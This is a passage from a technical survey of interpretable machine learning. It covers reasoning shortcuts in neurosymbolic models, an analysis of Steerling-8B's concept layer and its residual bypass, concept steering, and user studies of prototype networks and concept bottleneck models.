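Such solutions are called reasoning shortcuts. The model predicts the training labels correctly and obeys the rule, but its concepts are not the intended ones. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives a more serious example. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, so a model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops correctly. If an engineer reuses the model's concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might not stop for pedestrians.

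### Counting shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues count shortcuts by considering every map α from the true concepts g to readings. With β as the rule, the number of shortcuts is

(number of maps α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

Subtracting 1 excludes the true reading from the count. The count covers only deterministic shortcuts, which always give the same concepts the same reading. In the digit example, six of the 10⁵ maps fit, so there are five shortcuts.

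The count depends on the rule, the combinations in the training data, the training loss and the architecture. The architecture matters because a network that processes both images at once can assign different values to the same digit in different pairs. Seven pairs of digits add up to 6, nine add up to 10 and seven add up to 12, so such a network has 7 · 9 · 9 · 7 = 3,969 ways to fit the four sums. For exclusive-or, it has 16 ways, compared with two for a network that processes each bit separately.

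Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, trace shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as flipping both bits. They show that checking whether two values can be swapped is not enough, because longer cycles of values may still satisfy every rule. Deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) explains that the symmetries are useful because an evaluation can treat two shortcuts as the same failure if relabelling the values turns one into the other.

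### When the labels determine the concepts

A concept is identifiable if the rule and the training data leave only one possible meaning for it. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that if there are no deterministic shortcuts, every model that fits the labels as well as possible has the intended concepts and rule, up to a consistent renaming. This holds even when the model has to learn the rule. The theorem assumes that each image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the label. The head must also be "peaked", which means that splitting probability between two readings with different labels never makes it more confident than the more confident reading alone. DeepProbLog's head meets this condition.

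Digit addition has no shortcuts if the training data contain every pair and the same network reads each digit separately. Pairs of equal digits are enough to rule shortcuts out, because 0 + 0 = 0 forces the network to read 0 as 0, 1 + 1 = 2 forces it to read 1 as 1, and so on up to 9. With exclusive-or, equal pairs don't determine how the network reads each digit, because two zeros and two ones have the same output.

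*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, with two bits, C₁ and C₂. If the label is 2C₁ + C₂, each of the four combinations has its own label, so the model must get both bits right to predict the label correctly. If the label only indicates whether at least one bit is 1, three combinations share a label, so the model can confuse them and still predict the label correctly.

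### Correct labels and wrong concepts in trained models

The table shows F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for DeepProbLog, which has the correct rule in every task. The first three rows come from Bortolotti and colleagues and the others from Marconato and colleagues.

| Task | Labels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits, all pairs | 98 | 99 |
| Whether the sum is odd or even | 99 | 43 |
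| Class of a scene with 2–4 objects | 99 | 25 |
| Sum of two digits, 16 of 100 pairs | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Product of two digits, three pairs | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| Sum and product, the same three pairs | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Driving decisions from street scenes | 71.4 | 39.4 |

The first row supports the theory, since the model learned to read digits without any digit labels. The second row used the same kind of images, but its labels gave only whether each sum was odd, which narrows down the digits much less.

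Eight of the 16 pairs in the fourth row have only even digits and the other eight have only odd digits, which lets a model swap the two groups. DeepProbLog's labels were imperfect here, but another method, which uses the rule as a training penalty, scored 99.3 on labels and only 0.2 on concepts.

These experiments isolate the problem that a correct, readable head does not by itself determine what its inputs mean. The prediction depends only on the exposed readings, so there is no bypass. Unlike the identity head, this head performs a nontrivial computation, and its formula is correct. The problem also arises without leakage. In the solution with t = 9, each reading carries exactly as much information as the true digit, but under the wrong label.

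### Reading each digit separately

Processing the digits one at a time with a shared network reduces the 3,969 solutions of the four sums to six and requires no extra labels. Marconato and colleagues tested this on full digit addition and on the exclusive-or of three bits. They trained three types of neurosymbolic model until each had 30 runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly. All the exclusive-or runs and 83–100% of the addition runs learned a shortcut when the models processed the inputs together, but none did when the models processed them separately.

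The result for three bits does not carry over to two, because flipping three bits changes whether the number of ones is odd, so the flip can be detected from the labels, while flipping two bits leaves this unchanged. The method also requires separate objects that the designer can locate. In a street scene, locating them requires hand-drawn boxes or an object detector, which adds its own errors.

### Labelling some concepts

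In the example with four sums, labelling the images of one digit would remove all five shortcuts, because how the model reads one digit determines how it reads the others. But this depends on how the sums connect the digits. Takemura and colleagues give an example with the digits 0 to 3, where the only sums are 0 + 3 and 1 + 2. Labelling the 1 also settles the 2, but the model can still swap 0 and 3. They show that in favourable cases the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of competing readings. In the worst case, someone has to label every digit on which the readings disagree.

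If the network predicts all concepts together, it can learn the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong, so ruling out every shortcut may require labelling every combination. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces the labelling to a few examples per concept. The network averages their feature vectors and classifies a new image by its distance from these averages. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, this removes as many shortcuts as full concept labels do, provided the concepts form separate clusters in latent space.

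Training can also fail to reach the solutions the theory describes. On the 16 pairs, adding concept labels left DeepProbLog's concept score at 0.1. The score rose to 88.0 when Marconato and colleagues also added an entropy term, which encourages the model to use all digits equally often. On the street scenes, concept labels raised the concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered the label score from 71.4 to 68.2.

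### Adding a second task

If a model must also predict the product, its readings have to satisfy both rules. In the example, the product of 0 and 6 alone removes all five shortcuts, since (t − 4)(10 − t) is 0 only for t = 4 within the allowed range. The results table shows the same effect, with a concept score of 99.8 for the sum and product together.

The second task has to be well chosen. If the model instead predicts whether the first digit is larger than the second, the correct answer is "no" for all four pairs. This rules out every value of t above 5, but t = 5 is still possible because the model then maps both 4 and 6 to 5. The designer also needs labels for the extra task, and many applications have no natural second task that removes all the shortcuts.

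### Reconstructing the image

A reconstruction penalty requires a second network to redraw each image from its concept reading and a separate description of the handwriting style. If the model reads both 4 and 6 as 5, the reading does not determine which digit to redraw. In the example, the penalty rules out the solutions with t from 5 to 8, because each gives two digits the same reading. It does not rule out the solution with t = 9, which misreads every digit but gives each a different reading.

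The reconstruction penalty needs no labels, but it adds a network to train, and redrawing a street scene is much harder than redrawing a digit. On the 16 pairs, reconstruction alone left the concept scores of all three methods at 0.1 or lower. Reconstruction combined with concept labels and the entropy term raised DeepProbLog's score to 96.2.

How the designer connects the rule to the network may also matter. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) encode rules and constraints in a single matrix and conclude that such choices are critical to reducing shortcuts.

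### Keeping several readings open

If some shortcuts remain, the model's output can at least reflect uncertainty about the concepts. A method called bears trains several networks to fit the labels with different readings and averages their outputs. With one network for each of the six solutions, the average would give an image of a 4 an equal probability of being each digit from 4 to 9, while every network would still predict the right sums. In the driving example, the networks would give the same reading for green lights but different readings for pedestrians and red lights, so users would know which concepts to distrust.

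This removes no shortcuts, but it shows where concept labels would help most. The overview by Marconato and colleagues reports that five to ten networks are enough, though all of them must be trained. A single network that treats the readings as independent can't do the same. For the bits 1 and 0, it should split the probability equally between (1, 0) and (0, 1). If it gives each bit an independent 50% chance of being 1, half the probability goes to (0, 0) and (1, 1), which have the wrong exclusive-or. NeSyDM, a method from 2026, avoids this with one diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step. Its confidence fits its accuracy at least as well as that of bears.

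### When the model also learns the rule

Most hybrid models learn their head from data, which allows even more shortcuts. For the odd-or-even task with digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts if the rule is given and about 100,000 if the model has to learn it.

One experiment used a concept bottleneck model trained on this task without any pairs in which an even digit comes before an odd one. A model can fit such data by reading each digit only as odd (1) or even (0) and subtracting the second reading from the first. This gives 0 for two odd or two even digits and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one, but −1 for the missing pairs. The trained model's label score was 0.99 on the kinds of pairs it had seen and 0.01 on the others.

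Labelling all the digits raised the score on the missing pairs to only 0.40, because the model could still learn the wrong rule. Training it on the rule with true digits, without labelling the images, left the score at 0.01. Doing both raised the score to 0.97. On the odd-or-even task, reconstruction, the entropy term and contrastive learning did not improve the concepts or the rule, even when combined. Contrastive learning trains the network to give altered copies of an image the same reading.

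## Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept layer before its output

Predicting the next word of an arbitrary text depends on more concepts than anyone can list, unlike adding two digits, which follows a rule a person can write down. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable AI models, has nevertheless put a concept layer into a general language model. Its February release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes the model as the first interpretable one that can trace everything it writes to the prompt, to concepts a person can understand and to its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) describes the design in detail and makes a more limited claim.

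Most of Steerling-8B is a transformer, the kind of network used in nearly all current language models. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 100,000. During training, a mask symbol replaces random tokens, and the model learns to fill in the originals. It writes text in blocks of 64 masked positions, filling one position at a time.

For each position, the transformer produces a vector h, the last hidden state. An ordinary model passes h straight to a linear output layer, which gives every possible token y a score, or logit, of h · W_y. Steerling-8B has a concept layer between the transformer and the output layer, and this layer contains about 4% of the model's parameters. The transformer is the backbone, and the concept layer and output layer form the head.

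### Three parts that always add up

The concept layer splits h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

k̂ = Σ k_i K_i,  û = Σ u_j U_j,  ε = h − k̂ − û

Two small networks take h as input and output activations between 0 and 1. The activations k_i are for 33,732 "known" concepts, which have names such as "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations", and the activations u_j are for 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which have no names during training. Each concept has a learned direction, K_i or U_j. In the finished model, only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown concepts are used at each position. The residual ε is the rest of h.

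Because the output layer is linear, the logit is a sum as well:

ℓ_y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

The first two terms split further into one contribution per concept, as in an additive head. This decomposition is exact, as Madsen and colleagues emphasise, but it would be exact for any concepts. Suppose that for the token "lease" the known concepts contribute 2, the unknown concepts 5 and the residual 1, for a logit of 8. If the known-concept network failed and returned only zeros, the residual would rise from 1 to 3, and the logit would still be 8. Using random concept directions or swapping the concepts' names would also change only how the 8 is divided.

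As long as the residual stays in the sum, the output layer receives h, and the model makes the same predictions as it would without the concept layer. The residual can carry anything the concepts leave out, so the split constrains the model only to the extent that training discourages it from using the residual or someone removes the residual afterwards.

An earlier version of the design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no such bypass and passed only k̂ + û to the output layer. The released model keeps the residual when it generates text. In tests on models with a billion parameters, Madsen and colleagues found that leaving out the residual reduced capability too much. Guide Labs had reported in February that removing it from Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Both can be true, since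 a model can do well on several benchmarks and still lose ability elsewhere.

### The four losses

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

L = L_LM + λ₁ · L_concept + λ₂ · L_rec + λ₃ · L_indep

1. The language modelling loss, L_LM, measures how well the model predicts the masked tokens.
2. The concept loss, L_concept, compares the known concepts with labels. A label applies to a whole chunk of text, so the model first combines a concept's activations at the chunk's masked tokens: 1 − Π_t (1 − k_t). Activations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give 1 − 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.838.
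3. The reconstruction loss, L_rec, trains û to match what is left of h after subtracting the directions of the concepts on the chunk's label.
4. The independence loss, L_indep, penalises covariance between k̂ and û, so that the unknown concepts do not repeat the known ones.

One high activation anywhere in the chunk can satisfy the concept loss, so pretraining does not tie a concept to the words that express it. Because the independence loss detects only linear relationships, the unknown part can still carry information about a known concept in a nonlinear form.

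The reconstruction and independence losses update only the unknown-concept network, not the transformer, so the unknown part resembles a sparse autoencoder trained alongside the model. Its 101,196 directions come from a compressed table that lets û vary in only 256 dimensions, while h has several thousand, so some residual is nearly unavoidable.

Two further techniques encourage the model to use the concepts. Dropout sets randomly chosen values of the residual to zero, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% in later training. Teacher forcing replaces the predicted known concepts with the labelled ones, always at the start of pretraining and half the time later on. Teacher forcing limits leakage because the output layer often does not receive the predicted activations, so it cannot rely on extra information in them.

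Pretraining covered 1.2 trillion tokens. Mid-training, a second stage of 150 billion tokens, reduced teacher forcing to zero so that the model would learn to work with its own predictions, as it must when in use. Without teacher forcing, though, the language modelling loss can again push extra information into the concept activations.

### Labelling 11 billion chunks

No one could label this much text by hand, so Madsen and colleagues built an automatic system called Atlas:

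1. Split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of roughly a paragraph each. Have the language model Mistral Small 3.1 describe every chunk with short tags, which yields about 14 million different tags.
2. Sort the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning and discard incoherent clusters. Have the same language model name the rest, and merge near-duplicates.
3. Train a smaller network to predict which concepts apply to a chunk, and run it on all 11 billion chunks of the training text.

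Nearly all the resulting concepts are topics. About 80 concern tone, 38 concern references to demographic groups, and eight are relevant to AI alignment.

A language model rated the concepts' relevance to their chunks from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that a concept was at least minimally present. Concepts derived directly from the tags averaged 3.50, while those predicted by the smaller network, which supplied the labels for Steerling-8B, averaged 2.94.

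In a separate study of the concept names, nine human annotators shared 100 concepts, usually with three people per concept. For each concept, they saw a list of words that occur unusually often in chunks with that concept. They found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases, were undecided in 27%, and called the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a second round, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 for the names of similar concepts.

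This is good evidence that the language model names word lists at least as well as people do. But the study concerns the concept library and did not involve Steerling-8B, so it doesn't show whether Steerling-8B's activations match the names.

### Checking the activations against the names

The concept loss does not answer this, even though it is only 0.002. It is an average over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. In a held-out sample, the labelling network assigned about eight concepts per chunk. With that many labels, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002.

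Guide Labs reports in its release post that Steerling-8B detects known concepts in new text with an AUC of 96.2%, where guessing would give 50%, so the activations do track the labels. Since the labels come from Atlas, the result inherits the labelling network's mistakes. It also does not show whether an activation carries information beyond the concept it is named for.

Madsen and colleagues also examined how each concept affects the output. They listed the tokens whose logits a concept's direction raises most and had Mistral Small 3.1 rate how well these tokens fit the concept's name. The average rating after mid-training was 3.77 out of 5, a real achievement because no pretraining loss directly optimizes for this match. However, Mistral Small 3.1 had also named the concepts, and the test measures which words a concept promotes, not when it becomes active.

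The unknown concepts got their names only after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes looking at the tokens that each concept's direction promotes and choosing a label if the tokens share a theme. Some directions have clear themes, such as British spelling, typing errors, or words for "you" in six languages. On a coherence measure computed from the model's representations, most unknown concepts scored between 0.20 and 0.30, and most known ones between 0.35 and 0.45. A language model rated the two groups about equally crisp and useful.

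These names are post-hoc explanations, like the names of directions in a sparse autoencoder. Madsen and colleagues criticise sparse autoencoders because different training runs find different features. They argue that their design avoids this problem by fixing the concept library before training, but that argument applies only to the known concepts.

### What "concept contribution" counts

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each prediction passes through the concept layer by a quantity called concept contribution:

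(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

The measure counts unknown concepts as explained. For the token "lease", named concepts contribute 2, unknown concepts 5 and the remainder 1, so the measure is 7/8, or 87.5%, although the named concepts supply only 25%. The reported values in the table combine both kinds of concept, so readers cannot tell from them how much the named concepts contribute.

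| Stage | Concept contribution | Fit of names to promoted tokens (1–5) | Independence loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 85.1% | 3.73 | 1.907 |
| After mid-training | 87.6% | 3.77 | 1.546 |
| After instruction training | 89.3% | 3.81 | 2.863 |

Even the combined figure can overstate how much the concepts affect the model's choice of token. A language model chooses between tokens by comparing their logits, so a contribution that is the same for every token has no effect on the choice. Suppose the token "lake" also gets 2 from the known concepts and 5 from the unknown ones, but nothing from the residual. "Lease" then has the higher logit, 8 to 7, entirely because of the residual, even though concept contribution is 87.5% for "lease" and 100% for "lake".

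The absolute values also hide contributions that cancel out. If the concepts contribute 6 and −5 and the residual contributes 1, the concept contribution is 92%, but the residual supplies half of the total of 2.

The February benchmark test is better evidence than the percentages because it avoids both problems by removing the residual and measuring how much performance drops. The result suggests that known and unknown concepts together provide most of what those benchmarks require. Removing the unknown concepts as well would show how much the model can do with known concepts alone.

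### Scaling and the cost in capability

Designers of interpretable models often worry that the cost grows with size. To test this, Madsen and colleagues trained language models with and without the concept layer, using backbones of 10 million to 5 billion parameters. Some filled in masked tokens like Steerling-8B, while others wrote from left to right like most language models. The researchers then fitted curves to the lowest loss achieved with each amount of computation C, in the form

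loss = a · C^α

For the masked models, α was −0.053 without the concept layer and −0.072 with it. Taken literally, these values mean that the concept models improve faster with scale. Madsen and colleagues do not claim this as a benefit, because the concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, which weakens those models and makes the curve steeper. They conclude that interpretability worsens performance by a small offset that stays constant as models grow.

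The data support this conclusion only loosely. The report refers to three orders of magnitude of computation, but the budgets it lists for the concept models run from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a 31-fold range. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times more than the largest of these. Another fit, which included model size and the amount of training text, predicted its loss fairly well (2.61, compared with an actual 2.72). This shows that concept models scale predictably, but it doesn't show how much better an 8-billion-parameter model would be without the concept layer.

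At full size, Steerling-8B was compared with other developers' models from 2023 to early 2025. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B, 60.0% for Llama 3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with 27.9% for Llama 2 and 55.4% for Llama 3. The six models in the first comparison used 2 to 16 times as much computation as Steerling-8B, and their training data differed too, so these results can't show whether the concept layer lowers scores.

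The interpretability measures generally improved with computation. For concept contribution, though, the forecast depends on the curve fitted. A curve based only on computation rises towards 100%, while one that also accounts for model size and training text fits the small models much better and levels off at about 86%. Steerling-8B has since slightly exceeded that level, so it is unclear from either curve whether larger models would stop needing the residual.

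### Steering a model towards a concept

Guide Labs also uses the concepts to control what the model writes. To steer it towards concept c, the software scales the direction K_c to length 1, multiplies it by a strength γ and adds it to the hidden states at masked positions. It does this at every layer from a chosen one onwards:

h⁽ˡ⁾ → h⁽ˡ⁾ + γ · K_c / ‖K_c‖

Steering edits the transformer's internal states before they reach the concept layer. Later layers process the change in ways that nobody has interpreted, so a successful steering test does not confirm that the output is a simple sum of contributions from the concept layer. To suppress a concept, the software subtracts the concept's direction and also lowers the logits of tokens that the concept promotes.

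*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) shows how injecting concepts changes what the model writes about. Given a prompt about things to know before starting, the unsteered model writes about installing computer games. With concepts injected, it writes about other subjects from the same prompt. In a test with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each, a language model judged how strongly the target concept appeared and how good the text was. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371.

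Madsen and colleagues compared steering with putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. The table shows the scores for 72 random concepts, on scales from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two, so it is low if either is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
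| Steering, after pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Before mid-training, steering produced more of the concept than the prompt did, but the text was much worse. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. The researchers concluded that the model had not learned to respond to injected directions, because its training had not included them.

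They therefore taught the model to respond to steering by injecting concepts during four short phases of mid-training and adding two losses. One loss trained the concept layer to activate the injected concept, and the other trained the model to give more probability to words typical of that concept. Steering improved, and in a separate test this training had almost no effect on benchmark scores. Even so, steering worked only about as well as the prompt had on the earlier version of the model.

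Because the added training rewards the model for responding to a concept's direction, successful steering mainly shows that the model learned this response. If a direction steers well without such training, that is some evidence that the model already used it for the concept. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants a working control.

### What Guide Labs means by inherent interpretability

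Madsen and colleagues define inherent interpretability relative to particular questions about a model, such as which concepts contributed to a token. Their definition has five conditions:

1. The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output.
2. The explanation predicts the effect of changing a variable to within a tolerance ξ.
3. Training covered changes of that kind.
4. The names describe the variables accurately.
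5. The variables account for at least a fraction ζ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

They call this "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and say they do not claim that people can understand the entire model, down to every neuron. This claim is much more modest than the February post might suggest. They also discuss leakage, using the example of a "sports" variable that contains hidden information about gender. Such a variable could satisfy the first three conditions and fail the fourth.

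The design of Steerling-8B makes the first two conditions easy to meet. If a known concept contributes 2 to a logit and someone halves its activation while holding the other parts fixed, the logit falls by exactly 1. The same would be true of a random direction with a made-up name. (If the software recalculated the residual after the change, the logit would not change.) The claim that people can understand the predictions therefore depends on accurate names and sufficient coverage. The definition sets no minimum for coverage, and the reported contribution scores include the unknown concepts.

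Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) survey language models with built-in interpretability in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They count a model as intrinsically interpretable if changing its readable components directly changes its output. They include models that let other information bypass those components, but say that such models "trade partial structural fidelity for enhanced capability". Steerling-8B's residual involves the same trade-off.

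Training activations to match labels might make the concepts look meaningful without making the model's output depend on them. The residual test partly addresses this concern, because the model still works on some benchmarks when its output is computed from concepts alone. However, that output might depend mostly on the unknown concepts.

### From the prompt to the concepts

The concept layer explains the step from h to the output. For the much larger computation that produces h, Guide Labs offers integrated gradients, an existing method that estimates how much each word in the prompt affects a logit. The method gradually changes a word's vector from a neutral starting point to its real value and adds up the effect on the logit. Ismail and colleagues also apply it to concept activations to find which words made a concept active.

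The method needs a starting point that means "no word here". Researchers often use a vector of zeros, but this never appears in training, so the model's response to it may be arbitrary. The mask symbol is a better choice for Steerling-8B, which saw it often in training and has learned to treat it as missing information. However, the method also passes through mixtures of the mask and the word, which training does not cover. Even perfectly accurate scores for each word would not explain how the transformer got from "deposit" and "landlord" to a concept from tenancy law.

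The link to training data is weaker. The release post refers to the training data that "drove the output", but in the technical report, Madsen and colleagues say their method finds passages similar to the output and that they do not claim these passages caused it.

### Concept layers deeper in the network

Other designs read concepts from inside the transformer as well as at its end. *Gated Concept Adapters* attaches small networks to several layers of an existing language model. Each network turns its layer's hidden states into a short list of concept activations, and the prediction head receives only a summary of these lists. Unlike Steerling-8B, the model has no residual that bypasses the concept activations.

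The stricter bottleneck lowers F1 more on some tasks than on others. For toxic comments, the main F1 score fell only from 0.716 to 0.708. For 28 emotions, the average F1 fell from 0.523 to 0.459, but only to 0.509 when the adapters were attached to a frozen model that had already learned the task.

The hardest test was to fill in a missing verb from the full vocabulary of Qwen, a general language model. The correct verb was among the model's five best guesses 75.7% of the time, compared with 81.0% for the same model without the concept layers. Setting the most important concept activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct verb by 0.316 on average, compared with only 0.004 for the same number of random activations. The prediction therefore depends on the concepts, but an explanation would be long because a typical sentence used about 546 of the 768 activations.

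Reading concepts at more layers shows the depth at which evidence for a prediction becomes available, but it does not make the layers readable, because each still passes its complete hidden states to the next. The paper acknowledges that its method is not a full decomposition of the backbone.

Gao and colleagues describe designs that change the flow of information in other ways. Codebook Features approximates hidden states inside the network with combinations of a few vectors from a learned list, so it constrains more of the computation than a layer at the end does. The vectors have no predefined meaning, and the method's designers tested it only on fairly small models. The Backpack language model gives every word several fixed "sense" vectors and predicts from a weighted sum of them. People can inspect each word's vectors, but the network computes the weights from the whole context, and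 how it does so remains unexplained. Like Steerling-8B, CB-LLM has an unnamed channel beside its concepts. It uses adversarial training to remove concept information from this channel, which could catch relationships that a covariance penalty misses.

It is hard to say which of these designs works best because, as Shani (2026) points out in *From Found to Designed*, no common benchmark compares how faithful or stable their concepts are. Building concepts into a model also doesn't settle how to distinguish a concept the model really represents from a feature that merely correlates with the label. Shani suggests retraining models from different random starting points and checking whether the same concepts return. When researchers did this for sparse autoencoders, only a fraction of the features reappeared. Extending the test to models with built-in concepts is still an open problem.

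## What people can do with a readable head

A readable head can be useful even on an opaque backbone if it lets people do something they could not do with a black box. They might predict the model's output, notice its errors, correct them, or make better decisions with its help. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, someone who can predict that a model will call a bird a gull may not know whether the bird is a gull.

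### Predicting the model's output

Wong and colleagues' crowdworkers could often predict the output of a sparse linear layer. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran similar tests in 19 online studies with 50 people each. They tested BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and compared them with ordinary image networks using GradCAM, a post-hoc method that highlights the regions that mattered for a prediction.

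In one task, Kim and colleagues showed participants a photograph and four explanations, one for each of four possible classes, and asked which class the model had predicted. They hid the class names so that knowledge of birds would not help. With BagNet, participants identified the predicted class for only 50.4% of the birds the model had classified correctly and 30.0% of those it had misclassified, when guessing would give 25%. With GradCAM, the figures were 69.2% and 53.6%. BagNet's predictions should have been easy to identify, because it predicts the class with the most strongly coloured heat map.

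BagNet's heat maps are exact and GradCAM's are only approximate, so exactness did not make the explanations easier to use. The comparison is imperfect because GradCAM was applied to a different network. Kim and colleagues suggest that BagNet's maps for the leading classes look too similar for people to distinguish easily. Printing the total under each map would have made the task trivial without giving people any more information about the patches.

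Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise HIVE for covering only two prototype networks on one dataset and for relying on fine-grained ratings, which people use differently. They also object that it hid the similarity scores and marked prototypes with rectangles that could cover more than the matching area. In their own study, they compared six prototype networks on photographs of birds, cars, and cats and dogs. They asked participants to make simple choices and accepted only crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test.

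In their version of the prediction task, participants saw the ten most active prototypes for a photograph, the matching regions, the relative similarities and a class number for each prototype. The table shows how often they predicted the model's output, along with results from two other tests. A prototype counts as clear if people accepted the marked region as a relevant part of the subject. A match counts as similar if they thought the prototype and the matching region showed the same thing.

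| Model | Clear prototypes | Similar matches | Output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

People predicted ProtoPNet's output almost perfectly, although they found most of its matches unconvincing. This is probably because they could see which class number came up most often, or had the highest similarities, without looking at any pictures. The task therefore shows that people can follow the head's arithmetic, but not that they understand the features. ProtoPool's output was harder to predict because each of its prototypes can belong to several classes.

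The percentages are also somewhat inflated, because Davoodi and colleagues used only photographs where the top ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. For ProtoPool, this was true of only 12% of bird photographs, and even 100 of its 202 prototypes reproduced just 39% of decisions.

### Noticing errors

In another HIVE task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The table shows how often they accepted predictions for bird photographs.

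| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

The explanations from ProtoPNet and BagNet helped a little, since people accepted correct predictions 18 to 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, though some people may also assume that a computer is usually right. The study cannot show how much the explanations contributed to people accepting wrong predictions, because no group judged predictions without explanations. Such a group would have had no basis for judging, since the class names were hidden.

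Participants also tried to pick the correct class from four, each with its own explanation. When the model was right, they succeeded in 71.2% of cases with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When it was wrong, the results were close to guessing for GradCAM (26.4%) and slightly better for BagNet (32.0%). Kim and colleagues did not test the prototype networks on cases where the model was wrong. Because ProtoTree's full explanations had overwhelmed people in a pilot study, participants made only the last two of its up to ten decisions.

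People can check a prototype explanation by seeing whether the two patches look alike, but this works poorly when similarity in the latent space differs from visible similarity. In HIVE, people's similarity ratings were almost uncorrelated with ProtoTree's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the correlations were in the expected direction but not significant. Each seems to rest on only ten data points, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship.

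Davoodi and colleagues got clearer results. In every model they tested, people judged fewer than half of the matches to be similar. Since these models classify most photographs correctly, an unconvincing match is only weak evidence that a classification is wrong. The researchers also trained a TesNet with only seven prototypes, one for each group of cats and dogs. It was about 88% accurate, but its prototypes looked very unlike the regions they matched. To be classified correctly, a photograph only has to be closer to the right prototype than to the other six, which doesn't require a close resemblance.

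People valued the explanations anyway. Kim and colleagues asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before participants preferred it. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses, such as self-driving cars.

### Correcting concept scores

Most experiments on correcting CBMs replace the scores with recorded labels. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) let people make the corrections. In one study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in another, 342 classified photographs as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows. Each model had six yes-or-no concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

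Bogani and colleagues assigned participants to four groups. The first worked without help, the second saw the model's label, and the third saw the label and the detected concepts. The fourth could also switch concepts on or off and see whether the label changed. Everyone classified ten items without feedback. For the three groups with support, the model was right on eight of the ten.

People mostly corrected the right concepts. In the email study, they changed 22% of the concepts that disagreed with the recorded labels and 9% of those that agreed. In the bird study, where the features are easier to judge, they changed 33% and 5%. But in each study, about a third of the people who could change concepts never changed any.

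Corrections were associated with more accurate answers only for birds. Participants classified 88% of birds correctly when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Because participants chose when to intervene, these results do not show that the corrections caused the difference.

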